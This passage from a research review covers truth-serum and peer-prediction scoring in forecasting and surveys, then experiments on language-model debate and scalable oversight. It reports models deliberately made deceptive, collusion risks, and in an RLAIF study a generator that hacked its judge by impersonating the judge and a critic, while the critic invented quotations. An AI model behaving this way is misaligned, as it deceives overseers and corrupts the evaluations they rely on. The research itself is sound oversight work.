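The baseline forecasts could later be checked, and two teams of proven forecasters had both been much too optimistic. The median forecast for 2020 was about 100,000 deaths below the actual total of just under 379,000. For 2021, the median forecast was about 110,000 deaths, with a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but the country had passed 300,000 by the end of September. Other projections for 2020 were similar at the time, so reciprocal scoring may not have caused the error. Forecasters can also misjudge the total but still rank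 the policies correctly.

Karger and colleagues also asked the forecasters, anonymously, whether they had reported their true beliefs. Of the 19 who completed the survey, 12 said they always had. The other seven said they sometimes had not, and estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by 15% on average. The most common reason, given by seven people, was that their own team's median, even if wrong, seemed a good guide to the other team's. Four thought the other team might be biased, and three thought they might have information the other team lacked. The theory predicts these distortions, although the forecasters thought they were small.

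Later research on similar policies supports parts of the ranking. A study of 114 European regions found that limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures, and that strict mask rules probably did more than closing schools and universities. Other studies found little evidence that contact tracing reduced deaths. But several also found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues reply that their version was stricter than most American orders. That may be true, but if differences in definition can explain a mismatch, the matches are also weaker evidence that the ranking was right.

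### Asking psychologists whether they had broken the rules

In a 2012 survey, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec used Bayesian truth serum to ask psychologists about questionable research practices, such as leaving out inconvenient results. They emailed 5,964 academics at major American universities, and 2,155 responded. For each of ten practices, respondents said whether they had ever done it, then estimated what share of other psychologists had and what share of those would admit it.

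The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not pay respondents for their scores. Instead, they donated to charities the respondents chose. They told one group that truthful answers would increase the donation, and linked to Prelec's article in *Science*. They told the control group only that they would make a donation.

| Practice | Admitted in the control group | Admitted with truth serum |
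|---|---|---|
| Not reporting all of a study's measures | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Reporting only studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Claiming to have predicted an unexpected finding | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Only the increases for unexpected findings and for stopping early were statistically significant after a correction for testing ten practices. Across the nine practices other than falsifying data, the average admission rate rose from 33.0% to 36.6%.

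John and colleagues assume that higher rates are more accurate, because people rarely confess to shameful things they have not done. They also found that truth serum had a larger effect on answers about practices that respondents considered harder to defend, as expected if it made people more honest. However, this pattern depended heavily on data falsification, which very few people admitted. When that practice was excluded, the correlation fell from 0.94 to 0.59 and was no longer significant.

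Even if the answers did become more honest, the formula may not be the reason. John and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of the incentive from that of asking people to be truthful. Lehmann adds that the theorem did not apply to this survey. Under the theorem, honesty is the best strategy if everyone else is honest, but the survey asked respondents how many of their colleagues would lie. The theorem also requires that respondents' estimates of how common a practice is differ only because of their own behaviour, which is unlikely among people who have worked in different laboratories.

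The survey attracted most attention for its estimates of how many psychologists had engaged in each practice. The estimates combined the admission rate with respondents' guesses about their colleagues. The estimate for data falsification was 9%, although only 1.7% had admitted it.

Fiedler and Schwarz (2015), in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, argue that such figures are far too high. They consider some questions so ambiguous that an honest researcher could hardly answer "no". For example, nobody reports every study that failed, because journals will not print them all. They also object that the share of people who have ever done something does not show how often it happens.

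They therefore surveyed 1,138 German psychologists with clearer questions, and asked those who admitted to a practice what percentage of their published findings it had affected. While 47% had at some point claimed to have predicted an unexpected result, this applied to only about 10% of findings. Across all ten practices, admission rates were about five times as high as the rates per finding.

Fiedler and Schwarz also doubt that psychologists know enough about their colleagues to make useful guesses. They asked 35 graduate students in the Netherlands what percentage of all hypothesis tests involved each practice. This percentage should be much lower than the share of researchers who have ever used the practice, but the students' answers were close to the American admission rates. If people guess from a general impression, their predictions are a poor basis for estimating the truth or scoring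 one another's honesty.

A survey of PhD candidates shows how much the wording can matter. Van de Schoot, Winter and colleagues (2021), in *The Use of Questionable Research Practices to Survive in Academia*, described a researcher who deletes unusual data points to get a significant result, and asked candidates whether they would try to publish the result. 48.8% seemed to say yes, but many had added that they would do so only if the article described the deletions. Counting these answers as "no" lowered the figure to 12.5%. The candidates had answered honestly, so a better incentive for honesty would not have corrected the first figure.

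These criticisms apply to the estimates of how common the practices are, but they do not explain why truth serum raised admissions, because both groups in the American survey answered the same questions. *Questionable research practices among Italian research psychologists* reports an average admission rate of 27.3%, close to the 29.9% in the American control group. A cross-national survey from 2024, *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, found that many researchers in all fields had used such practices, but not systematically.

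### Truth serum for distant energy prices

Lehmann also reviews a 2019 study by Zhou and colleagues that used truth serum for long-term energy forecasts. Experts chose from several ranges of possible price changes. For oil prices in Australia, the formula gave high scores to experts who predicted a rise of 11–25% or at least 51%, but a negative score to those who predicted 26–50%.

Lehmann considers this senseless and concludes that the experts did not meet the theorem's assumptions. The formula treats each range as a separate label and does not account for which ranges are next to each other, so an expert can lose points for a forecast that lies between two that score well.

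### Forecasting human extinction

In March 2022, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposed using reciprocal scoring to forecast threats to humanity's survival. Whenever organisers asked a question that would take decades to settle, they would also ask forecasters to predict the other team's median answer, so that forecasters could get feedback within days. The proposal treats the method as a "silver standard", to be trusted only as far as it proves useful in predicting real outcomes or reducing bias and noise.

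That June, the Forecasting Research Institute began the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran through October with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The tournament rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for explanations that helped others forecast better. Participants also predicted one another's forecasts.

Months of debate did little to bring the experts and superforecasters closer to agreement. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. People who were especially worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. The worried group's forecasts were extreme for the distant future but not for the next few years.

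A disagreement this large is a problem for reciprocal scoring. Suppose a superforecaster believes that the risk is 0.4%, and the organisers pay her for matching the experts' median. If she understands the experts well, she will answer 3%, which doesn't reveal her own view. Asking for her own forecast separately, as the 2022 proposal does, would separate the two numbers. But the quick feedback would then measure how well she predicts the experts, and she would still have to wait until 2100 to learn whether her own forecast was any good.

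*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have since been settled, including some on AI, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on these questions.

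Both groups underestimated AI progress. On average, the superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, and the experts had given 24.6%. Across the settled questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found no link between people's accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk, so the experts' smaller error on AI progress doesn't show that their view of extinction is more accurate too. Someone could also predict how fast AI will improve and still be wrong about whether it will kill everyone.

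The same gap limits what we can infer from someone's skill at predicting other people's forecasts. The institute notes that people with this skill tend to be more accurate on short-range questions, but that it is unclear whether they are also more accurate on long-range ones.

### A market that paid out before the results arrived

Sometimes the true answer to a question arrives too late to be used for paying people. Forsell and colleagues (2019) ran a prediction market in which psychologists bet on the results of Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated published experiments to see whether they would produce the same findings. The experiments took much longer than planned, so the organisers paid the traders according to the final market prices. When the results came in, the market had correctly predicted 75% of them.

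Lehmann points out that the traders in this apparent success for self-resolving markets had expected the real results to determine their pay. They therefore had the usual reason to bet on what they believed. None of them objected to the change, but traders who expected it next time could bet on how they thought the others would trade instead.

When researchers will repeat only a few experiments, Lehmann suggests partial checking, as with the regraded student essays. An organiser could collect forecasts for ten studies and score only the forecasts for studies that researchers later repeat.

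## Experiments scoring language models against one another

The 2005 peer-prediction method requires its designer to know what each answer implies about the next, which nobody can work out in advance for every possible text. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, used a language model to apply the method to written reviews of scientific papers, where machine-written text can look informative but offer little insight. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) then applied scores of this kind to reviews written by models.

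Qiu and colleagues extended the approach from reviews to answers in general, and also used the scores to train a model.

### Source, target and expert

Several models, called participants, answer the same question. For each pair of participants, one is the source and the other is the target. Another model, the expert, gives the probability of the target's answer twice, once without seeing the source's answer and once after seeing it. The source's score is

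ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer)

where P is the expert's probability. The roles rotate, so every participant gets a score as a source. Targets earn nothing, but no participant knows which role its answer will have.

Suppose the target is asked whether 221 is prime and answers that it is not, because it equals 13 × 17. A small expert that cannot factor 221 gives this answer a 10% chance (the probabilities here are invented). If an honest source points out that 13 divides 221, the expert raises the chance to 40%, and the source scores ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39. If a deceptive source argues that 221 is prime, the expert lowers the chance to 5%, and the source scores ln(0.05/0.1) = −0.69.

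The expert does not need to know whether 221 is prime. But if the target had also said that 221 was prime, the lie would probably have scored higher than the honest answer.

The expert reads three earlier questions with answers from two students, "Alice" and "Bob", and then a new question with Alice's answer. The researchers measure the probability the expert gives to Bob's exact words. This probability is tiny for an answer of several hundred words, but only the ratio between the two probabilities matters.

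### What the two theorems require

Under Theorem 1, if all participants and experts share a common prior, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. A source's expected score depends on how much its answer reveals about the target's answer, and distorting or withholding information cannot make it reveal more. However, other equilibria may give the same expected scores. For example, participants who all disguised their answers with the same code would score no lower if the expert knew the code.

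The theorem also assumes that the expert knows how the participants' answers are related. A very small model can hardly know this about much larger models, so the theorem does not directly cover the weak experts that make the method attractive.

Theorem 2 allows priors to differ, as long as everyone's prior is an independent draw from the same population and the differences between priors are limited. If there are enough participants and experts, nobody can gain more than a small amount, ε, by being the only one to lie. A lie designed to exploit one expert's unusual beliefs gains little when many other experts also affect the score. The theorem requires the number of participants and the number of experts each to be at least

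16(I + L)/ε × ln[(I + L)/ε + |A|/δ]

Here, I is the most that one participant's answer can change the log-probability of another's, L is the most that log-probabilities can differ between priors, |A| is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails.

If I and L are both 1, ε is 0.1, δ is 5% and there are four possible answers, the formula gives about 1,470 participants and the same number of experts. For free text of up to about 1,000 characters, it gives about 1.6 million of each. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the training experiment had four participants and one expert. Variety may also be hard to find, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that errors are about as correlated between AI judges from different providers as between judges from the same provider.

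### Repairing a deceptive model

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine and law. They rewrote the questions to require free-form answers and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 50,000 deceptive answers. This made the model less accurate.

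To repair the damaged model, the researchers had four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answer the questions, one of them with instructions to deceive. An expert model with only 135 million parameters scored the answers. The researchers then trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer.

The model regained most of the accuracy it had lost. Peer scores from the 135-million-parameter expert also worked better than ratings from an ordinary AI judge, even one with 7 billion parameters.

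These conditions favoured the method. Three of the four participants were honest copies of the model under repair, so many of the preferred answers probably resembled what it would have said before the damage. The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model, so the experiment shows that peer scores can restore lost accuracy but not whether they can increase it further. The researchers also chose all the pairs before this training began, so the model could not try new answers and discover which ones exploited the expert's weaknesses, as it might in reinforcement learning.

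### Weak experts and strong deceivers

A second set of experiments tested whether the scores could reveal which answers were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to write false but convincing answers. They repeated this with participant models of 2, 8 and 27 billion parameters and expert models of 135 million to 7 billion.

Peer scores separated honest from deceptive answers better as the participants grew larger relative to the expert, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. Judges that rated each answer from 1 to 10 did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judges' size.

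The prime-number example shows why a weak expert might help. A strong expert can factor 221, so it might give the target's correct answer a 90% chance without any help. An honest source could raise this to 95% and a deceptive one could lower it to 85%, for scores of 0.05 and −0.06. The weak expert relied on the source much more, so honesty scored 1.39 and deception scored −0.69. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror who needs an informant's testimony only when the case is too hard to work out alone.

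A simpler explanation for the trend is that honest answers resemble one another, so the expert only has to spot the answer that differs from the rest. One test of this used participants from different model families, and another used equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants. The trend remained in both, which makes the simpler explanation less likely, although correct answers from different families may still share details such as "13 × 17".

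Smaller experts were not always better. When both participants were versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the honest one scored higher on 79% of questions with a 360-million-parameter expert, 44% with a 3-billion-parameter expert and 74% with a 7-billion-parameter one. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing an expert by testing several on questions with known answers, which requires some ground truth.

Predicting whether an answer is correct is a different task from predicting whether the model meant to deceive. The table shows how closely each score correlated with correctness, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

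| Size of expert or judge | Peer score | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer scores from the two largest experts favoured wrong answers. Qiu and colleagues explain that correlations with a right-or-wrong label tend to be low even for a good score, but that does not account for this result. Using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge would have worked better than using it to produce peer scores.

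Averages over whole subjects give a stronger correlation of 0.50, but the correlation varied widely between subjects. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models' priors differ less in science and mathematics. If so, the method is weakest on questions where people would also disagree, such as the effects of a policy nobody adopted.

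*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) also found that scores based on shared information resist manipulation better than judges do. After adversarial changes to the answers, its score still ranked a faithful answer above a problematic one more than 70% of the time, compared with 54–67% for judges and 50% for random ranking.

### When most participants deceive

In most of these experiments, the researchers made models deceptive by instructing or fine-tuning them. Qiu and colleagues also tested MisleadLM, a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human preferences, and found the same trend. But none of the deceptive models had a goal of its own to protect, and none colluded with the others.

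They came closest to testing collusion when they varied the number of deceptive models among four participants. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive model scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, they scored better than the honest ones.

A 360-million-parameter expert did better. Honest participants still scored higher when half the participants were deceptive, though results were mixed when three of the four were. The researchers also compared each participant's score with what it would have received by switching to deception while the others' answers stayed the same. With the small expert, honesty scored higher overall in this comparison, regardless of how many participants were deceptive.

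Real collusion could be harder to resist. The deceptive models had the same instructions, but they did not coordinate their false answers. If one answers that 221 is prime and another that it equals 11 × 21, neither answer helps much to predict the other. If they agreed on one false answer for each question, each model's answer would be a good predictor of the others'. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not cover such collusion.

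### Truth serum as a training reward

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used Bayesian truth serum to make a 3-billion-parameter model less sycophantic, or less inclined to change its answers to suit the user. They gave the model true-or-false questions, each with a user's opinion. For each question, the model produced 64 responses, each containing an answer and a prediction of how many people would say "true". The researchers treated each response as a separate respondent, calculated its truth-serum score, and used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely.

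All 64 responses come from one model, so they can plausibly share a prior, which people rarely do. Mytsyk and colleagues proved that in a large enough group, an honest response scores higher on average than one that repeats the user's view, even if some of the others are sycophantic. The proof assumes accurate predictions of how the group will answer, and it does not show that training will make the model less sycophantic. The score also cannot correct a mistake that the model's honest responses consistently repeat.

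In the experiment, the share of answers that changed under user pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The researchers also tried other rewards on the same 100 test questions. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Reward | Answers changed by pressure | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Full truth serum | −19 | +13 |
| Prediction score only | −14 | +11 |
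| Information score only | +24 | −29 |
| Peer truth serum | −15 | +14 |
| Robust truth serum | +11 | −13 |
| Correct answers | −18 | +17 |

Truth serum did about as well as rewarding correct answers, but the theory doesn't fully explain why. The prediction score helped even on its own, although it doesn't depend on the answer given. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest the instructions may have had an effect, since they told the model it would earn more for answers that were more common than expected. The human experiments have a similar problem, because the announcement may have mattered more than the formula.

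Robust truth serum, which Witkowski and Parkes designed for small groups, has a stronger guarantee than the original for 64 respondents, but it did not reduce sycophancy. Peer truth serum did, although its guarantee is weaker. It gives a larger reward for agreeing on a rare answer, and Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that this extra reward explains the reduction. They trained each version only once, so this needs further testing.

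The result also depended on the model. On the same test, three other models showed little change, although one of them had started with much less sycophancy. A fourth eventually gave the same answer to every question, so the user's opinion no longer affected its answers. The researchers had to use the correct answers to choose an earlier version of it. In a different test, where users repeated their objections, all five models kept to their answers longer on average, and the improvement was statistically significant for three.

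A model that reversed every answer would still score as well as an honest one, but Mytsyk and colleagues expect training to avoid this because the model starts out mostly honest, and any mixture of honesty and reversal scores lower. Where correct answers are available, though, truth serum is inefficient, since fine-tuning on labelled examples reduced sycophancy slightly more with about one-eightieth of the computation.

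### Scoring a panel of judges

Peer scores can also adjust models' verdicts without retraining. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had three models of about 7 billion parameters judge whether answers were correct. For each pair of judges, the method splits the questions into two sets and makes a two-by-two table for each set, counting how often the judges gave each combination of verdicts. The pair's score is the product of the two tables' determinants.

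Suppose each set has four questions, and the judges agree that two answers are correct and two are wrong. Each determinant is 2 × 2 − 0 × 0 = 4, so the score is 4 × 4 = 16. If one judge calls everything correct, both determinants are zero, and so is the score. An algorithm then repeatedly shifts each judge's probabilities towards verdicts that score higher.

On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, this method raised the accuracy of the judges' majority vote from 51% to 71%, while the best alternative method reached 60%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it raised accuracy from 9% to 23%, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

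The proof that honest answers score highest assumes that the judges' errors are independent, given the truth. Chen and colleagues argue that this holds because the models process the questions separately, but separate models can still have learned the same mistake. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Consensus is Not Verification* that when several models got a mathematics question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

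### Surprisingly popular answers among models

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tested whether the surprisingly popular rule and four other voting rules could find correct answers. They collected 25 answers per question from each of five models, along with predictions of how the vote would split. The questions covered common sense, facts, expert knowledge and recent events the models could not have learned about in training.

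No rule consistently beat taking a single answer. On the forecasting questions, every rule performed at chance level. On the expert questions, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time, but on the other question sets it was no better than chance. The surprisingly popular rule relies on an informed minority, which the models rarely included. The models were better at predicting one another's answers than at identifying the truth.

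Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond Majority Voting* how the rule can fail even when models' errors are independent. Suppose two models are always right and two guess at random between two answers. If both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied. Because the reliable models' answers predict each other, their agreement is unsurprising, and the rule chooses the guessers' wrong answer.

Ai and colleagues propose an inverse rule, which calculates what the models' answers would have predicted if each had given the other answer. In the example, it always chooses correctly. In a simulation with two possible answers and four models that were 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% accurate, the surprisingly popular rule was right 80% of the time, majority voting 85% and the inverse rule 90%. On three real datasets, using four strong models, the inverse rule beat majority voting by 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

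## Experiments with debate between language models

To test whether debate helps a judge, researchers use questions whose answers they know but the judge does not. Two debaters argue for opposite answers, usually for up to three rounds, and the judge picks a winner. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer and the judge can ask questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believes the adviser scores 50%.

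### Hiding the text from the judge

The debaters must have some advantage over the judge, and extra information is the easiest one to create. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges reading-comprehension questions about texts that the judges could not see. When the debaters were people, judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% after consultancy with a human adviser. When GPT-4 filled these roles, judges were right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy, which is not a significant difference.

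Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found a clear benefit from debate between language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The questions were about science-fiction stories, and a tool showed the judge which quotations were genuine.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

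The researchers also made the models more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the most convincing one. This made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy. The result supports the hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute, at least when a quotation can settle the question.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that debate beat consultancy across their nine tasks. When the text was hidden from the judge, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone, except with the weakest judge. Judges did better still when they read the text themselves. On mathematics, logic and science questions, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, debate brought little or no improvement. Much of the earlier gain may therefore have come from debaters giving the judge evidence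 from the hidden text.

They also let the adviser choose which answer to defend, as a model would in training. Judges were then about equally likely to believe the adviser whether its answer was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made judges much better at rejecting wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

These studies mostly told existing models to debate without training them for it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first gain in judges' accuracy from training debaters, after an earlier attempt had found no significant increase. But its debaters had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so the study could not show whether debate teaches a model to give better answers.

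### Training with and without a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model judges the answers and its verdicts are the reward. The main danger is reward hacking, where the trained model learns to exploit the judge's errors instead of doing the task.

The researchers trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics problems. As Alice, the generator, the model wrote a solution. As Bob, the critic, it wrote a critique of that solution, with a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was the judge and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes favoured Alice, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The judge stayed fixed during training and could solve about two-thirds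 of the problems itself. The trained model initially solved slightly fewer but soon overtook the judge.

The baseline had no Bob, and the judge saw only Alice's solution. Another comparison used verified rewards, where Alice earned 1 if her final answer matched the answer key and 0 otherwise. In the other versions, the researchers used the key only to measure accuracy.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems | Reward over time | Accuracy after the peak |
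|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% | Kept rising | Fell |
| Debate | 74.7% | Rose less | Held |
| Verified rewards | 77.3% | Same as accuracy | Levelled off |

Debate's peak was 2.1 percentage points above the baseline's, which closes about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the run with verified rewards. The gain is small and is based on four debate runs, three baseline runs and only one run with verified rewards. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is really higher, but they concede that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

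The results after the peak matter more, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked. In the baseline, the rising reward would make training look as if it were still going well. With debate, training past the peak did little harm to accuracy.

Slower learning may explain part of this difference by delaying the hacking. To keep the game stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. But slower learning cannot be the whole explanation, because Alice still had time to become more accurate than the baseline ever was.

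### What Alice and Bob learned

In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order, and the secretary always types the top one. At lunch, we know only that the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters. Late in baseline training, Alice assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. The judge accepted Alice's solution, in which Alice also wrote that "Bob can't find flaws" and that the judge would follow the logic, although no Bob took part.

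About 90% of Alice's solutions impersonated the judge or Bob in this way by the time baseline training was 30% complete. The judge also became more superficial, and its written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

With debate, Alice did not develop these habits, although she still took shortcuts. Bob learned to point out steps she had skipped, but also to quibble over the wording of problems. He was instructed to confirm correct solutions but rewarded only when the judge rejected a solution, and late in training he rarely conceded. In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe him using bold type and capitals to insist that Alice had made a catastrophic mistake.

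Kenton and colleagues do not mind if Bob lies, because developers would discard him after training and keep only Alice's first answer. His job is to criticize her solutions as harshly as possible, so that she learns to produce ones that withstand it. But in early trials without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The researchers now think that debate training leads to a hacked judge unless something restrains the players. Their word limit also has a drawback, since a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

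Kenton and colleagues describe a similar but less encouraging experiment by another team. The generator's accuracy rose in that experiment too, but hacking got worse as the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They point out that the other team's model could already solve most of the problems before training, and they think this is why the team limited how long the model could reason.

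In a further test, they weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The baseline then hacked the judge sooner. Debate held up better, and did best when Alice could reply to Bob, with accuracy nearly matching that of ordinary debate with the normal judge. But the arguments were poor. In the version without a reply, Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution. When Alice could reply, she answered him with accusations in capital letters.

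The researchers also told Alice to give convincing wrong answers. Training overrode this instruction, and her accuracy peaked at about the same level as before. The same happened in the baseline with the normal judge, so debate alone does not explain the result. The researchers call this a mild test because a model that had acquired deceptive aims through training might be harder to correct.

All these results come from mathematics problems with known answers, and an answer counts as accurate if the final result is correct, even if the reasoning is wrong. Kenton and colleagues leave open whether debate also helps with open-ended research or value judgements, where a judge may find it harder to tell a sound argument from one that is merely plausible. A developer who used debate to estimate the death toll under a mask mandate could see that Bob was winning too often, but could not tell whether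 Alice was becoming less accurate.

### When the judge is much weaker

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, compared many models as debaters and judges. On a test of common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning debates, which suggests that improving the judge is worthwhile even if the debaters improve too. They rated models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage should win about 91% of games. When the overseen model was 400 points stronger than its overseer, they estimated a success rate of 51.7% for debate and 9–14% for three other oversight games. Debate's higher rate is little evidence that it works better, because a judge who flips a coin gets 50% in debate, while random players almost never win the other games.

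*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps a judge that can see the whole problem. One model proposed an answer, another could agree or disagree with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The tasks were programming problems and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The table compares debate with consultancy, using a score that weights recognising right and wrong answers equally.

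| Debater and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% and 29% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% and 13% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% and 65% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% and 59% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% and 52% | −0.2 |

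The last two differences are not significant. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge did much less checking once a critic had spoken. A gap in problem-solving ability does not explain the pattern, since two of the pairs have a gap of about nine points but only one of them benefited.

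Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. They later added mathematics problems and concluded in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) that debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of ability.

### Human judges and contested claims

People often have an opinion on a question before they judge it. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. Debates between two copies of GPT-4o raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (61.4% before and 60.0% after).

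Most of debate's advantage came from people with mainstream views, whom a single adviser often talked out of a correct answer. They switched from right to wrong in 23% of consultancies but only 9% of debates. Sceptics were 4.7 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but the difference was not significant. Language models that imitated the participants' backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, better than the participants themselves.

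A larger study suggests the opposite about model judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected one judgement from each of 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. By design, about half began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised individual judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the change under consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%, was not significant. The improvement from debate is real but modest, since the debate group started almost nine points below the 50% expected from guessing.

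When Carro and colleagues asked about a related question instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They say the benefit carried over, but the rise was not statistically significant. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy more, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Results for model judges were mixed. Without instructions about prior beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. These models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate had less room to help. Panels of model judges did not help either. On panels of copies of the same model, a lone judge with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer did.

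### How closely the experiments match the theorems

In most of the theorems, debaters narrow their dispute until the judge has only one small claim to check, but in nearly all of these experiments the judge read the whole exchange and ruled on the original question. Kenton and colleagues' judge, for example, had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct. Finding a mistake in her reasoning did not settle that, so the judge might still have had to solve the problem itself.

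Longer debates also rarely helped. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, three rounds were no better than one, and Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave almost all of the benefit. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether models can break hard questions into checkable parts, or about obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, came closer to testing these questions by training models to play a version of prover-estimator debate on long-text reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but they present the outcome as a case of misaligned incentives.

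The theorems also assume that both sides play as well as they can. Kenton and colleagues looked for signs of this by matching each version of Alice with slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. After about 40% of training, neither player was clearly improving, and the researchers saw no cycles in which old strategies came back. This suggests that training had settled, but not that the players had found the best strategies. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also rely on starting with models that are not misaligned, since misaligned models could collude to fool the judge.

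Finally, the judge has to be right about the last step. Bob learned to recognise wrong solutions fairly well when the researchers trained him on his own with the answer key, but he made slow progress when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. The researchers suspect the judge was too erratic or too hard to persuade.

Human checkers make mistakes too. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse a person who questions a single model and accepts its claim only after enough checks have passed. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to be accepted, but also gives the person another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. If the person carries out each check correctly 95% of the time and the model always answers adequately, the analysis guarantees only about a 60% chance that a true claim will pass ten checks.

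## Experiments with consistency training

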